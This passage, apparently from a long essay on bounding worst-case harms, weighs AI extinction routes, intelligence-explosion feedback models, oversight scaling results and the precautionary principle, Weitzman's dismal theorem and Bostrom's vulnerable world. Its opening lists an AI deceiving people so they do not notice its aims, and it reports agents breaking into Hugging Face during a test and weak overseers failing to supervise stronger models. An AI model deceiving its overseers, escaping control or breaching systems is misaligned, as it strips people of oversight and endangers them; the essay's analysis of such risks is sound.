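- the aim of doing so
- control over physical systems, such as weapons, laboratories or factories
- the ability to persuade or deceive people, so that they helped it and did not notice what it was doing
- the ability to keep itself running once there was nobody left to maintain the power stations.

RAND researchers could not rule out human extinction from AI. According to ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist*, they found it possible but extremely difficult to bring about, and considered pandemics a bigger threat than the other two routes. The Sociable adds that an AI could still cause considerable devastation if someone programmed it to, gave it access to critical systems and let it make decisions.

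Yudkowsky and Soares would reject the first item on the list. They argue that an AI with aims quite different from ours might kill people as a side effect, as builders destroy an ants' nest that is in their way. An AI could also combine several methods. If a nuclear war and the famine after it killed 60% of people, and a pandemic then killed 90% of the rest, about 330 million would survive. That is a long way from extinction, which supports RAND's point that the last survivors are the hardest to reach. But a study of extinction alone can leave out harm on this scale.

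The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes an "accumulative" scenario, reported by The Debrief in 2024, in which smaller AI-related harms gradually weaken society until some critical event causes an irreversible collapse. A study that examines routes to extinction separately could miss this danger, because no single harm would look like such a route.

RAND's study is good evidence that an AI would find it hard to cause human extinction today, but the obstacles it identifies may not last. Better robots would weaken the fourth, and companies and armies weaken the second when they connect AI to their equipment. The study is therefore a poor basis for assuming a permanent limit on the harm AI could do.

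### Slow adoption and human control

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect people and institutions to limit the harm. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will change the world over decades, as electricity did. Factory owners took about 40 years to get much benefit from electric motors, because they had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work. Adoption is slowest where mistakes can kill people, since regulators and customers want evidence first.

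They also doubt that greater intelligence would bring as much power as Yudkowsky and Soares expect. They predict, for example, that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting elections or at persuading others to act against their own interests. And people can control a system without perfecting its aims, by limiting its permissions, monitoring it and cutting it off automatically when something goes wrong.

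Some evidence suggests that AI adoption is slow. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over three years. The paper also reports that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

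But the companies that build AI have adopted it quickly. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's statement that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding work grew 100-fold in six months. Slow average adoption doesn't limit harm if one fast adopter can cause it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were part of an internal test, so no customer had to approve them first.

Narayanan and Kapoor call their view partly a prediction and partly a recommendation about how to treat AI. The prediction is reasonable for most of the economy, but it does not set an upper bound on harm, because it depends on people keeping the power to slow things down.

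### When AI improves AI

All these arguments are harder to judge if AI systems can build better AI systems. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine far more intelligent than people could design even better machines, and that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this doesn't follow, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last.

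Suppose researchers double the efficiency of AI software, meaning that they need half as much computing to train a model of the same ability. The first doubling takes a year. The better models then help with the research, while the easiest ideas have already gone. If the help outweighs the loss of easy ideas, the next doubling might take 20% less time. If it doesn't, the next might take 25% longer. Continuing at the same rate gives these times:

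| | Each doubling takes 20% less time | Each doubling takes 25% more time |
|---|---|---|
| Second doubling | 9.6 months | 15 months |
| Fifth doubling | 4.9 months | 29 months |
| Tenth doubling | 1.6 months | 7.5 years |
| All ten together | 4.5 years | 33 years |

In the faster case, an infinite number of doublings would take only five years in total. No real process can do that, so the pattern would have to break before then.

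Cunningham and colleagues express the difference as an elasticity, *ε*. If a 1% increase in software efficiency raises the rate of improvement by *ε*%, each doubling takes 2^(1−*ε*) times as long as the one before. The faster case has an *ε* of about 1.32, and the slower one about 0.68. When *ε* is above 1, progress accelerates even if nobody adds researchers or computers, and they call this self-sustaining acceleration. In older industries, from farming to semiconductors, *ε* has been well below 1.

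When *ε* is below 1, progress in this model slows but never stops, unlike an infection with a reproduction factor below 1, which dies out. A weak feedback loop therefore does not put a ceiling on ability, and an AI could still become extremely capable, though it would take longer.

### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate by multiplying three quantities: how fast software improves relative to growth in research effort, how much better AI raises research effort, and how much better software raises AI's abilities. The loop sustains itself if the product is greater than 1. They put the first quantity at 1, because software efficiency and research inputs had both roughly tripled each year. They put the third at 6.5, measuring ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. For the loop to sustain itself, the second must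 therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point on the index must raise research productivity by more than about 15%.

Anthropic's engineers had reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues thought this was very likely an overestimate. Even if it were accurate, spreading it over the 16 points that Claude models had gained since February 2025 gives only about 9% per point, which makes the product about 0.56. They concluded that the loops were not currently strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration but seemed to be getting stronger.

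Both figures in that comparison could easily be wrong. The 9% is an average, and if the whole gain had come in the last eight points, the recent figure would be about 17%, which is above the threshold. The threshold could also be lower. The researchers cite one estimate that software efficiency grows tenfold each year instead of threefold, which would lower the threshold to about 7% if nothing else changed. But companies now use far more computing for AI-assisted research, so research effort may have grown faster than the researchers assumed, which would raise the threshold. In a note for METR (2026), two of them wrote that they could not rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration".

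On 28 September 2026, more than 20 researchers published a more urgent warning. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped to invent modern AI, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* summarises their argument. Only thousands of people now work on the most advanced AI, but companies could run enough copies of an AI researcher to add the equivalent of millions. Those copies would help to build better successors, which might compress years of progress into months. The researchers cite Anthropic's report that AI completed 26% of the company's AI research and development in August with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier.

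They think the feedback could overcome diminishing returns and tasks that are hard to automate, but don't claim it must. According to InfoCom, they accept that these obstacles, or a shortage of hardware, could slow or prevent an intelligence explosion.

A thousand times as many researchers would produce less than a thousand times as much research if they had to share the same computers. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. In a standard economic model with that share, research effort grows as the cube root of the number of researchers, so a thousandfold increase would multiply it by ten. If every experiment needed a fixed amount of computing, the extra researchers might add almost nothing. Nobody has tested either assumption over an increase that large.

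### A reproduction number for AI research

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, separates how strongly AI research feeds on itself from how far it can go. His reproduction number is

*R* = *χa*/*σ*,

where *a* is how much a gain in AI ability could raise the productivity of later research, *χ* is the fraction of that benefit that survives testing and reaches the next system, and *σ* is how quickly further progress gets harder. When *R* is above 1, a small extra gain leads to larger ones in later generations. When it is below 1, the extra gain has less and less effect, although ordinary research continues.

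Fast progress doesn't by itself show that *R* is above 1, because more money and computers can also speed it up. METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast as before is therefore weak evidence about *R*.

Burtsev simulated several strengths of feedback. He assumed that current methods have a maximum level of ability, with human-level AI at 50% of it and superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) at 80%. Without feedback, human-level AI arrives after 24 years. The peak values of *R* below are calculated from his formula.

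| Feedback strength (*a*) | Peak *R* | Years to human-level AI | Further years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 21 | 53 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 13 | 12 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

In the middle row, *R* starts at 0.75, rises just above 1 as more of the research is automated, and falls back to about 0.74 by the time AI reaches human level. Even the brief period above 1 leaves a lasting lead. In the last row, people would have less than six months between human-level AI and superintelligence.

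None of these scenarios exceeds the maximum, but only because Burtsev assumed there was one. He notes that a scientific breakthrough could raise it and start another period of acceleration. He chose the feedback strengths for illustration, so the years aren't forecasts.

Burtsev also shows that companies can pass the threshold together when none would do so alone. Suppose each gain at one of three companies leads to 0.7 further gains at that company and 0.2 at each of its two rivals, which copy its ideas and hire its staff. Each gain then leads to 1.1 further gains across the industry. A company that counted only its own further gains would get 0.7 and think it was safely below the threshold of 1.

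### What slows AI and what stops it

Computing power could limit AI's abilities in two ways. Some improvements only work on large computers, so they eventually stop helping if the computers don't get larger. AI might also be able to improve only part of the training process. If half the computing power used in training goes to a step that AI can't improve, eliminating the other half only doubles the overall efficiency.

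Both limits hold only while the stock of computers and methods stays the same. Burtsev supposed that superintelligence needs 100 times as much computing as human-level AI. That shortage would delay superintelligence but not prevent it. If computing grew by 25% a year, a 100-fold increase would take about 20 years. But Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold each year, and at that rate the increase would take less than four years.

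The time experiments take also limits the speed of progress. If a gain takes six months to reach the next generation of models, and *R* is 2, its effect can at most double every six months, however many researchers there are. Outside computing, an AI can't make cells grow or patients recover faster by thinking harder, though it might run more experiments at once or need fewer of them. These delays don't determine what it will eventually discover.

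Physical production is slower still. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes a feedback loop in which AI improves software from loops in which it improves chips or builds more of them. Only the software loop can run on existing machines, while a new chip factory takes years to build. Hinton and his colleagues similarly say that technological breakthroughs may have to wait for new supply chains, according to Moskovsky Komsomolets.

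Energy sets a final limit on the harm AI can do, but a very high one. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so a one-gigawatt data centre uses as much power as 50 million brains. Today's software is much less efficient than a brain at many tasks, but nobody has shown that it must stay that way. Sunlight supplies the Earth with more than a million times as much power as all data centres use. Like the 850-megaton limit for Castle Bravo, this limit is almost useless for planning.

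A ceiling on AI's abilities would not put a ceiling on the harm it could cause. A small amount of computing might be enough to design a virus, which would then spread without computers until too few people were left to infect. Limits on speed still matter because, like Freitas's heat limit on nanomachines, they give people time to notice a problem and respond.

### Why nobody can calculate the probability

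In May 2025, the physicist Max Tegmark told *The Guardian* that AI companies should calculate the probability of losing control of a superintelligence before they build one. He called this probability the "Compton constant", after Compton's estimate of the chance of igniting the atmosphere. Tegmark's own estimate was about 90%.

In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels, Baek, Kantamneni and Tegmark tried to measure how well weaker AI models can supervise stronger ones, using four games. They rated the players on the Elo scale used in chess. At a gap of 400 points, where the stronger player would normally win about ten games out of eleven, they estimated that a chain of overseers would succeed 52% of the time in a debating game and between 9% and 14% of the time in the other three.

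This calculation shows that supervision can fail as the gap grows. But its result varies more than fivefold between games, and nobody knows which game, if any, resembles controlling a superintelligence. A real developer could also use other safeguards or decide not to build the system.

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had established physics to work from, but there is no comparable theory for predicting what aims an AI will acquire from its training, how it will act on them, or how governments will respond. Chin notes that people usually describe the risk of extinction from AI vaguely, without setting out concrete steps from present systems to catastrophe, and that risk modelling has no universally accepted definition. Fault trees need a settled design, but an AI and the people trying to control it would keep changing their behaviour in response to each other.

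That leaves expert judgement, and experts disagree. At a July 2025 workshop held by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, some participants saw AI's role in research as the start of a rapid acceleration, while others saw it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools. In August 2025, experts gave a median chance of 20%, and superforecasters 8%, that the growth of "effective compute" (computing power combined with software efficiency) would triple by 2029. In May 2026, Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI would be able to build its own successor without help by the end of 2028. These forecasts cover different events, and none is a probability of losing control of AI.

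Cunningham and colleagues want AI companies to publish more of the figures needed for the researchers' calculation, such as how much of each company's research budget pays for running AI models, on which they found no public data. With such figures, outsiders could at least check whether the strength of the feedback loop was getting close to 1, although they still would not know what the resulting systems would do.

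## Deciding what to do when no limit can be proved

Governments and companies have to make decisions about AI, engineered viruses and nuclear weapons without knowing the most harm these could do. The best-known rule for such cases is the precautionary principle. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to put off cost-effective measures against it. The principle allows them to act without proof of harm, but gives them no way to decide when to stop a technology altogether.

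### Local harm and ruin

In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014), Taleb, Read and colleagues proposed a stricter rule for fewer cases. They would weigh costs and benefits in the usual way if the harm would stay in one place and people could recover from it. If the harm could spread through a whole system and end in ruin, a loss from which nobody can recover, they would forbid the activity unless its supporters showed with near certainty that it was safe.

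One of their arguments is about repetition. If each use of a technology has a chance *p* of causing ruin, and the uses are independent, the chance of ruin at some point in *n* uses is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If *p* is 0.1%, the cumulative risk is 9.5% after 100 uses, 63% after 1,000 and more than 99% after 5,000. Someone who judged each use separately might accept every one, because a 0.1% risk can look reasonable when the benefit is large.

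A small risk of ruin becomes a certainty only if people keep taking it and it doesn't shrink fast enough. Someone who takes a 0.1% risk once and never again has a 99.9% chance of surviving it. Taleb and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that people should treat any genuine risk of ruin "as if it were inevitable". The fact that repeated risks add up is a good reason to limit the total risk, but it doesn't show that every use is unacceptable.

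They also argue that ruin is infinitely bad because it is permanent, so even a tiny chance of it outweighs any benefit. But a one-in-ten chance and a one-in-a-billion chance of an infinite loss both have an infinite expected loss, so the calculation can't show that the second is better, although anyone would choose it. Doing nothing also carries some risk of extinction, for example from an asteroid.

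They get around this by treating some risks as practically zero, arguing that life has survived trillions of small natural changes over three billion years. But they then have to decide how small a risk people can ignore, and treating the harm as infinite was supposed to make that decision unnecessary.

### Genetically modified crops

Taleb and colleagues apply their rule to nuclear power and genetically modified (GM) crops. They would let governments weigh the costs and benefits of nuclear power, as long as its use was small enough to keep the harm local. (Taleb disclosed that a US nuclear industry association had paid him for lecturing in 2011.) They would put severe limits on GM crops, which can cross with wild plants, and nobody can then separate out the modified genes. In 2014, almost 90% of the maize and 94% of the soybeans in the United States were GM, so a hidden danger to health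 would reach nearly everyone.

Farmers have also changed crops for thousands of years by choosing which seeds to plant. Taleb and his colleagues reply that this happens slowly and in many separate places, so a harmful variety tends to die out locally. An engineer who puts a fish gene into a tomato skips this slow, local selection.

Critics point to the safety record of GM food. In a 2016 review, *Genetically Engineered Crops*, the US National Academies found no sound evidence that GM food was less safe than other food. They also compared disease in North America, where people had eaten GM food for about 20 years, with disease in western Europe, where people ate little of it, and found no difference they could attribute to the crops. Taleb and colleagues had already compared this kind of evidence to surviving a round of Russian roulette, and they want a very long record before it counts for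 much.

That answer is fair for dangers nobody has thought of, but it applies to new conventional crops too. In 1970, a fungus destroyed about 15% of the US maize crop because most of the plants shared a single conventionally bred trait. The Irish potato famine, which Taleb and his colleagues use as an illustration, involved no genetic engineering either. In both cases the danger came from planting nearly identical crops over huge areas. Taleb and his colleagues do name this practice as part of the problem, but the obvious remedy is to limit how much of the harvest depends on one variety, regardless of who bred it or how.

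GM crops also differ in how well they spread. Maize can barely scatter its own seeds, so its reproduction factor is below 1 without farmers, although its pollen can reach wild relatives in Mexico. A gene that protects a weed from weedkiller is much more likely to spread. A rule based on whether harm can spread should treat these cases differently.

### The victims of precaution

Stopping a technology can also hurt people. Golden rice is genetically modified to contain a substance the body turns into vitamin A. The World Health Organization has estimated that a lack of this vitamin blinds 250,000 to 500,000 children a year, and that about half of them die within a year of losing their sight. In April 2024, a Philippine court revoked the permits for growing golden rice, citing a lack of scientific certainty about its safety.

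In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) argued that the strong form of the principle offers no guidance. Every option creates some risk, including doing nothing, so the principle, applied consistently, would forbid them all. He thought it seemed useful only because people notice some risks and overlook others, partly through a mistaken belief that nature is benign.

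Taleb and colleagues reply that Sunstein fails to separate local harm from global ruin. They say they trust nature because of its long record, not because they assume it is benign. They point to alternatives to golden rice, such as adding vitamins to food, and compare the case for GM crops to urging people to play Russian roulette to escape poverty.

Their reply works if only one of the options could lead to ruin, but it helps less when both could. A ban on studying dangerous viruses makes a laboratory accident less likely, but may leave people less prepared for a natural pandemic, and an outbreak from either source could spread around the world. In such cases, Taleb and his colleagues would usually rather remove a source of danger than add a new intervention, because interventions have unforeseen side effects. That is a sensible starting point, but it is still necessary to estimate which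 danger is greater.

Sunstein later came to agree with them in part. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), he supported special precautions against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, provided that governments also count what the precautions cost.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman found in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that ordinary cost-benefit analysis can also give an infinite result. He started with 22 studies of how much the Earth would warm if the carbon dioxide in the air doubled. After a rough allowance for gases that warmer soils would release, he put the chance of eventual warming above 10 °C at 5%, and above 20 °C at 1%. His theorem doesn't depend on these figures, which he called "wildly uncertain". They now look too high, since the UN's climate panel concluded in 2021 that a doubling would very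 likely cause 2 to 5 °C of warming, not counting some of the slower effects.

Economists usually assume that the poorer people are, the more an extra unit of consumption is worth to them. In one common version, an extra unit is worth 100 times as much if consumption falls to a tenth of today's level, and 10,000 times as much if it falls to a hundredth. To find how much people today should give up to guarantee one extra unit in the future, an economist multiplies the unit's value at each possible level of consumption by the probability of that level, then adds the results.

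The total is finite if the probabilities follow a bell curve whose width the economist knows, because the probability of an extreme loss then falls extremely fast. In practice, the economist has to estimate the width from limited data. Allowing for error in that estimate gives a curve with heavier tails. More data make the tails thinner, but never thin enough to keep the total finite. The probabilities in this table are invented:

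| Consumption falls to | Value of an extra unit | Thin tail: probability | Value × probability | Heavy tail: probability | Value × probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 |
| 1/100 | 10,000 | 1 in 10¹² | 10⁻⁸ | 1 in 16,000 | 0.6 |
| 1/1,000 | 1 million | 1 in 10²⁷ | 10⁻²¹ | 1 in 81,000 | 12 |
| 1/10,000 | 100 million | 1 in 10⁴⁸ | 10⁻⁴⁰ | 1 in 256,000 | 391 |

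With the thin tail, the rows after the first add almost nothing to the total, but with the heavy tail each row adds more than the one before, so the total grows without limit. Weitzman called this result the "dismal theorem". People often summarise it as an infinite expected loss, but the infinite quantity is the value today of that guaranteed extra unit.

He knew that real losses can't be infinite, so he set a minimum level of consumption, below which people die or civilisation ends. This makes the answer finite but dependent on where the minimum is. In the table, a minimum of a hundredth of today's consumption gives a total of about 0.7, a thousandth gives 13, and a ten-thousandth gives more than 400.

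Weitzman tied the minimum level of consumption to how much people will pay to reduce their own risk of death. If a life is worth 100 times a year's consumption, the minimum is about a hundredth of today's consumption, and if it is worth 1,000 times, about a thousandth. Nobody knows the right figure for a whole civilisation. He thought the only legitimate way to avoid the problem was to have strong prior knowledge that limits the total damage, which an upper bound provides.

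### Nordhaus's reply

The economist William Nordhaus objected that the theorem needs two conditions. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, pointed out that people must regard near-zero consumption as infinitely bad, and that the tail must be heavy enough for their level of risk aversion. In his simplified version, the probability of ending up near a consumption level *c* is proportional to *c* to the power *k*, where a smaller *k* means a heavier tail. If *α* measures how strongly people dislike risk, the value of an extra unit is finite only when

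*k* > *α* − 1.

With an *α* of 2, which Weitzman considered plausible, the answer is finite if *k* is 1.5 and infinite if *k* is 0.5, so a heavy tail alone does not make the answer infinite. But Nordhaus assumed a heavy tail in consumption, while Weitzman assumed one in the logarithm of consumption, which corresponds to the number of tenfold falls in the table. In Weitzman's version, even mild risk aversion makes the answer infinite.

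Nordhaus's better argument is about the first condition. Suppose that deflecting an asteroid would cost $10 trillion. Anyone who regarded zero consumption as infinitely bad would pay that even if the chance of a collision were one in 10^1,000,000. No society behaves like this, so Nordhaus suggested treating zero consumption as extremely bad, but not infinitely bad.

A cap on the loss makes ordinary cost-benefit analysis possible again. If society valued avoiding the collision at $100 quadrillion, it should spend the $10 trillion only if the chance of a collision was above one in 10,000. Valuing it ten times as highly would lower that threshold to one in 100,000. The decision still depends heavily on a value people have to choose, much as Kent's acceptable risk for colliders fell when he counted future generations.

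Nordhaus also looked for evidence of tails heavy enough to cause trouble. He thought records of ancient climates put a secure, though fairly high, upper bound on warming. The tails he found in two databases of past economic disasters were not heavy enough. The economic evidence is weaker, because no database includes a collapse of the whole world economy. *Testing the dismal theorem*, a later study, used estimates of the damage done by each extra tonne of greenhouse gas. Two of the three climate models it examined did not support the theorem, but the third did when the calculation gave more weight to the distant future.

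Weitzman (2011) told his critics that he cared far more about his basic ideas than about the technical details. He and Nordhaus largely agreed on those ideas. Nordhaus accepted that rare events can strongly affect a decision even when the expected loss is finite, and he described a useful way to check whether they do. An official writing a building code for an earthquake zone could work out the safe distance from the fault for the worst earthquake expected in 100 years, then in 1,000 years, then in 10,000. If the distance stops changing, the official can ignore anything rarer. If it keeps growing, there is no natural cutoff beyond which the official can ignore rarer earthquakes.

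### Drawing balls from an urn

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, grey ones are mixed or moderately harmful, and a black one would by default destroy the civilisation that drew it. People can't put a ball back, because they can't un-invent a technology. Bostrom thinks they have drawn no black ball so far because they have been lucky, not careful.

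The main example in Nick Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" is a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Physicists in the 1930s could not have known that a bomb would need plutonium or enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. If just one person in ten million wanted to destroy a city, there would be about 800 such people today.

Bostrom also describes black balls that don't depend on such people. A new weapon might make it safe to strike first, and frightened governments would rush to do it. Billions of people might each do a little damage that added up to a catastrophe, as they would if the climate were several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide. Or an experiment might be unexpectedly dangerous, like a collider that produced strangelets.

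Nick Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make devastation extremely likely, unless states become much better at policing individuals and at cooperating. By devastation he means that at least 15% of people die, or that the world economy shrinks by more than half for over a decade. He claims that it would be unreasonable to feel confident that the hypothesis is false, but not that it is true.

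If every invention had a 0.1% chance of being a black ball, the chance of drawing one in 1,000 inventions would again be 63%. But this assumes that the draws are independent and the odds never change. The physicist Michael Nielsen takes the hypothesis seriously in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), but some of his points count against these assumptions. An invention's danger depends on what else exists. For example, fire does less damage in a city with fire engines and fire-resistant buildings, and whether a germ causes a pandemic depends on people's immunity.

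Suppose the first invention carries a 0.1% risk and each invention makes the next one 1% less dangerous. The total risk then never goes much above 10%, however many inventions there are. If each invention instead makes the next one 1% more dangerous, as cheaper tools for making DNA might do in biology, the total risk passes 80% after 300 inventions. We can't tell from the urn metaphor which case is closer to the truth.

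Inventors also know something about the technologies they choose to develop. Funders can favour protective technologies over dangerous ones, as Bostrom himself recommends. He also accepts that a danger can end when protection arrives. If an invention brought a 1% chance of catastrophe each year, the total risk would be about 10% if protection took ten years to develop and 39% if it took fifty.

A directed search can also find dangers that chance has missed. Nielsen argues that simple doomsday substances could exist even though none has arisen naturally, because only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of molecules have formed by chance, and someone who understood the chemistry could look in the right place. He imagines a planet covered in magnesium dust, with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide. Fire would be unknown there and would seem absurd until somebody learned enough chemistry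 to start one that spread across the planet. Nielsen has made only basic checks of whether this would work, but the example shows why a long history without disaster may not reassure people who have just learned something new.

Bostrom argues that a general defence against easy mass destruction would require constant surveillance of everyone in the world. A commenter on the essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* points out that critics often overstate his position, and quotes him as saying the case for surveillance is only as strong as the vulnerable world hypothesis is probable. Nielsen is very reluctant to accept such a system but wonders whether people could design one that protected their freedom. A worldwide police state could itself be an irreversible disaster, so it would need at least as much proof of safety as the technologies it was meant to control.

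### Practical measures

Less drastic measures can also reduce the danger. Bostrom suggests vetting the staff of some biological laboratories and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, instead of letting anyone buy a DNA synthesis machine. Which other measures make sense depends on how the harm would spread and who would lose if the technology were delayed.

Staged trials work well when harm stays local. A developer can try a technology ten times, then 100, then 1,000, and stop at the first sign of trouble. Taleb and colleagues think that progress has always come from such small steps, because everyone else learns from one person's failure. But when harm can spread, even one trial may be too dangerous. If a trial released an infection with an *R* of 2, starting from one case, half the time the infection would die out and the trial would look safe. The other half, it would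 start an epidemic.

Taleb and colleagues recommend barriers, which can keep harm local. Biologists at Asilomar called for one such barrier, weakened bacteria. Choosing reversible steps also helps. For example, a company can withdraw an AI model that runs only on its own computers, but not one that thousands of people have downloaded.

Agreeing on a risk limit before anyone calculates the risk prevents developers from choosing a limit that suits their result. The limit should cover all uses together. To keep the total chance of ruin below 1% over 1,000 uses, each use could carry a risk of no more than about one in 100,000. If ten companies each claimed the whole 1%, the total risk could be nearly 10%. Where nobody can calculate the risk, as with advanced AI, regulators would instead have to set a threshold for something they can measure, such as the system's capabilities.

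Safety arguments need independent reviewers because the chance that an argument contains a mistake can easily be larger than the limit it sets on the risk. A good panel for GM crops would include both specialists in probability and botanists. Taleb and colleagues want specialists in probability to judge the crops because they think assessing risk requires that expertise, but whether maize can spread without farmers is a question for botanists.

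Halting a technology gives the most protection while the halt lasts, but the benefits lost vary greatly. Halting work on mirror bacteria gives up little, but halting golden rice could leave some children blind if other sources of vitamin A don't reach them.

A halt also fails if some developers ignore it. Bostrom imagines that the Manhattan Project's physicists had found a 1% chance that a bomb would ignite the atmosphere, and needed ten more years to settle the question. Their leaders would have wanted everyone to wait, but might have gone ahead for fear that Germany would get the bomb first. Supporters of a halt therefore need a way to check that rival developers have stopped too. They also need to say what evidence would end the halt, as the 2025 statement against mirror life did.
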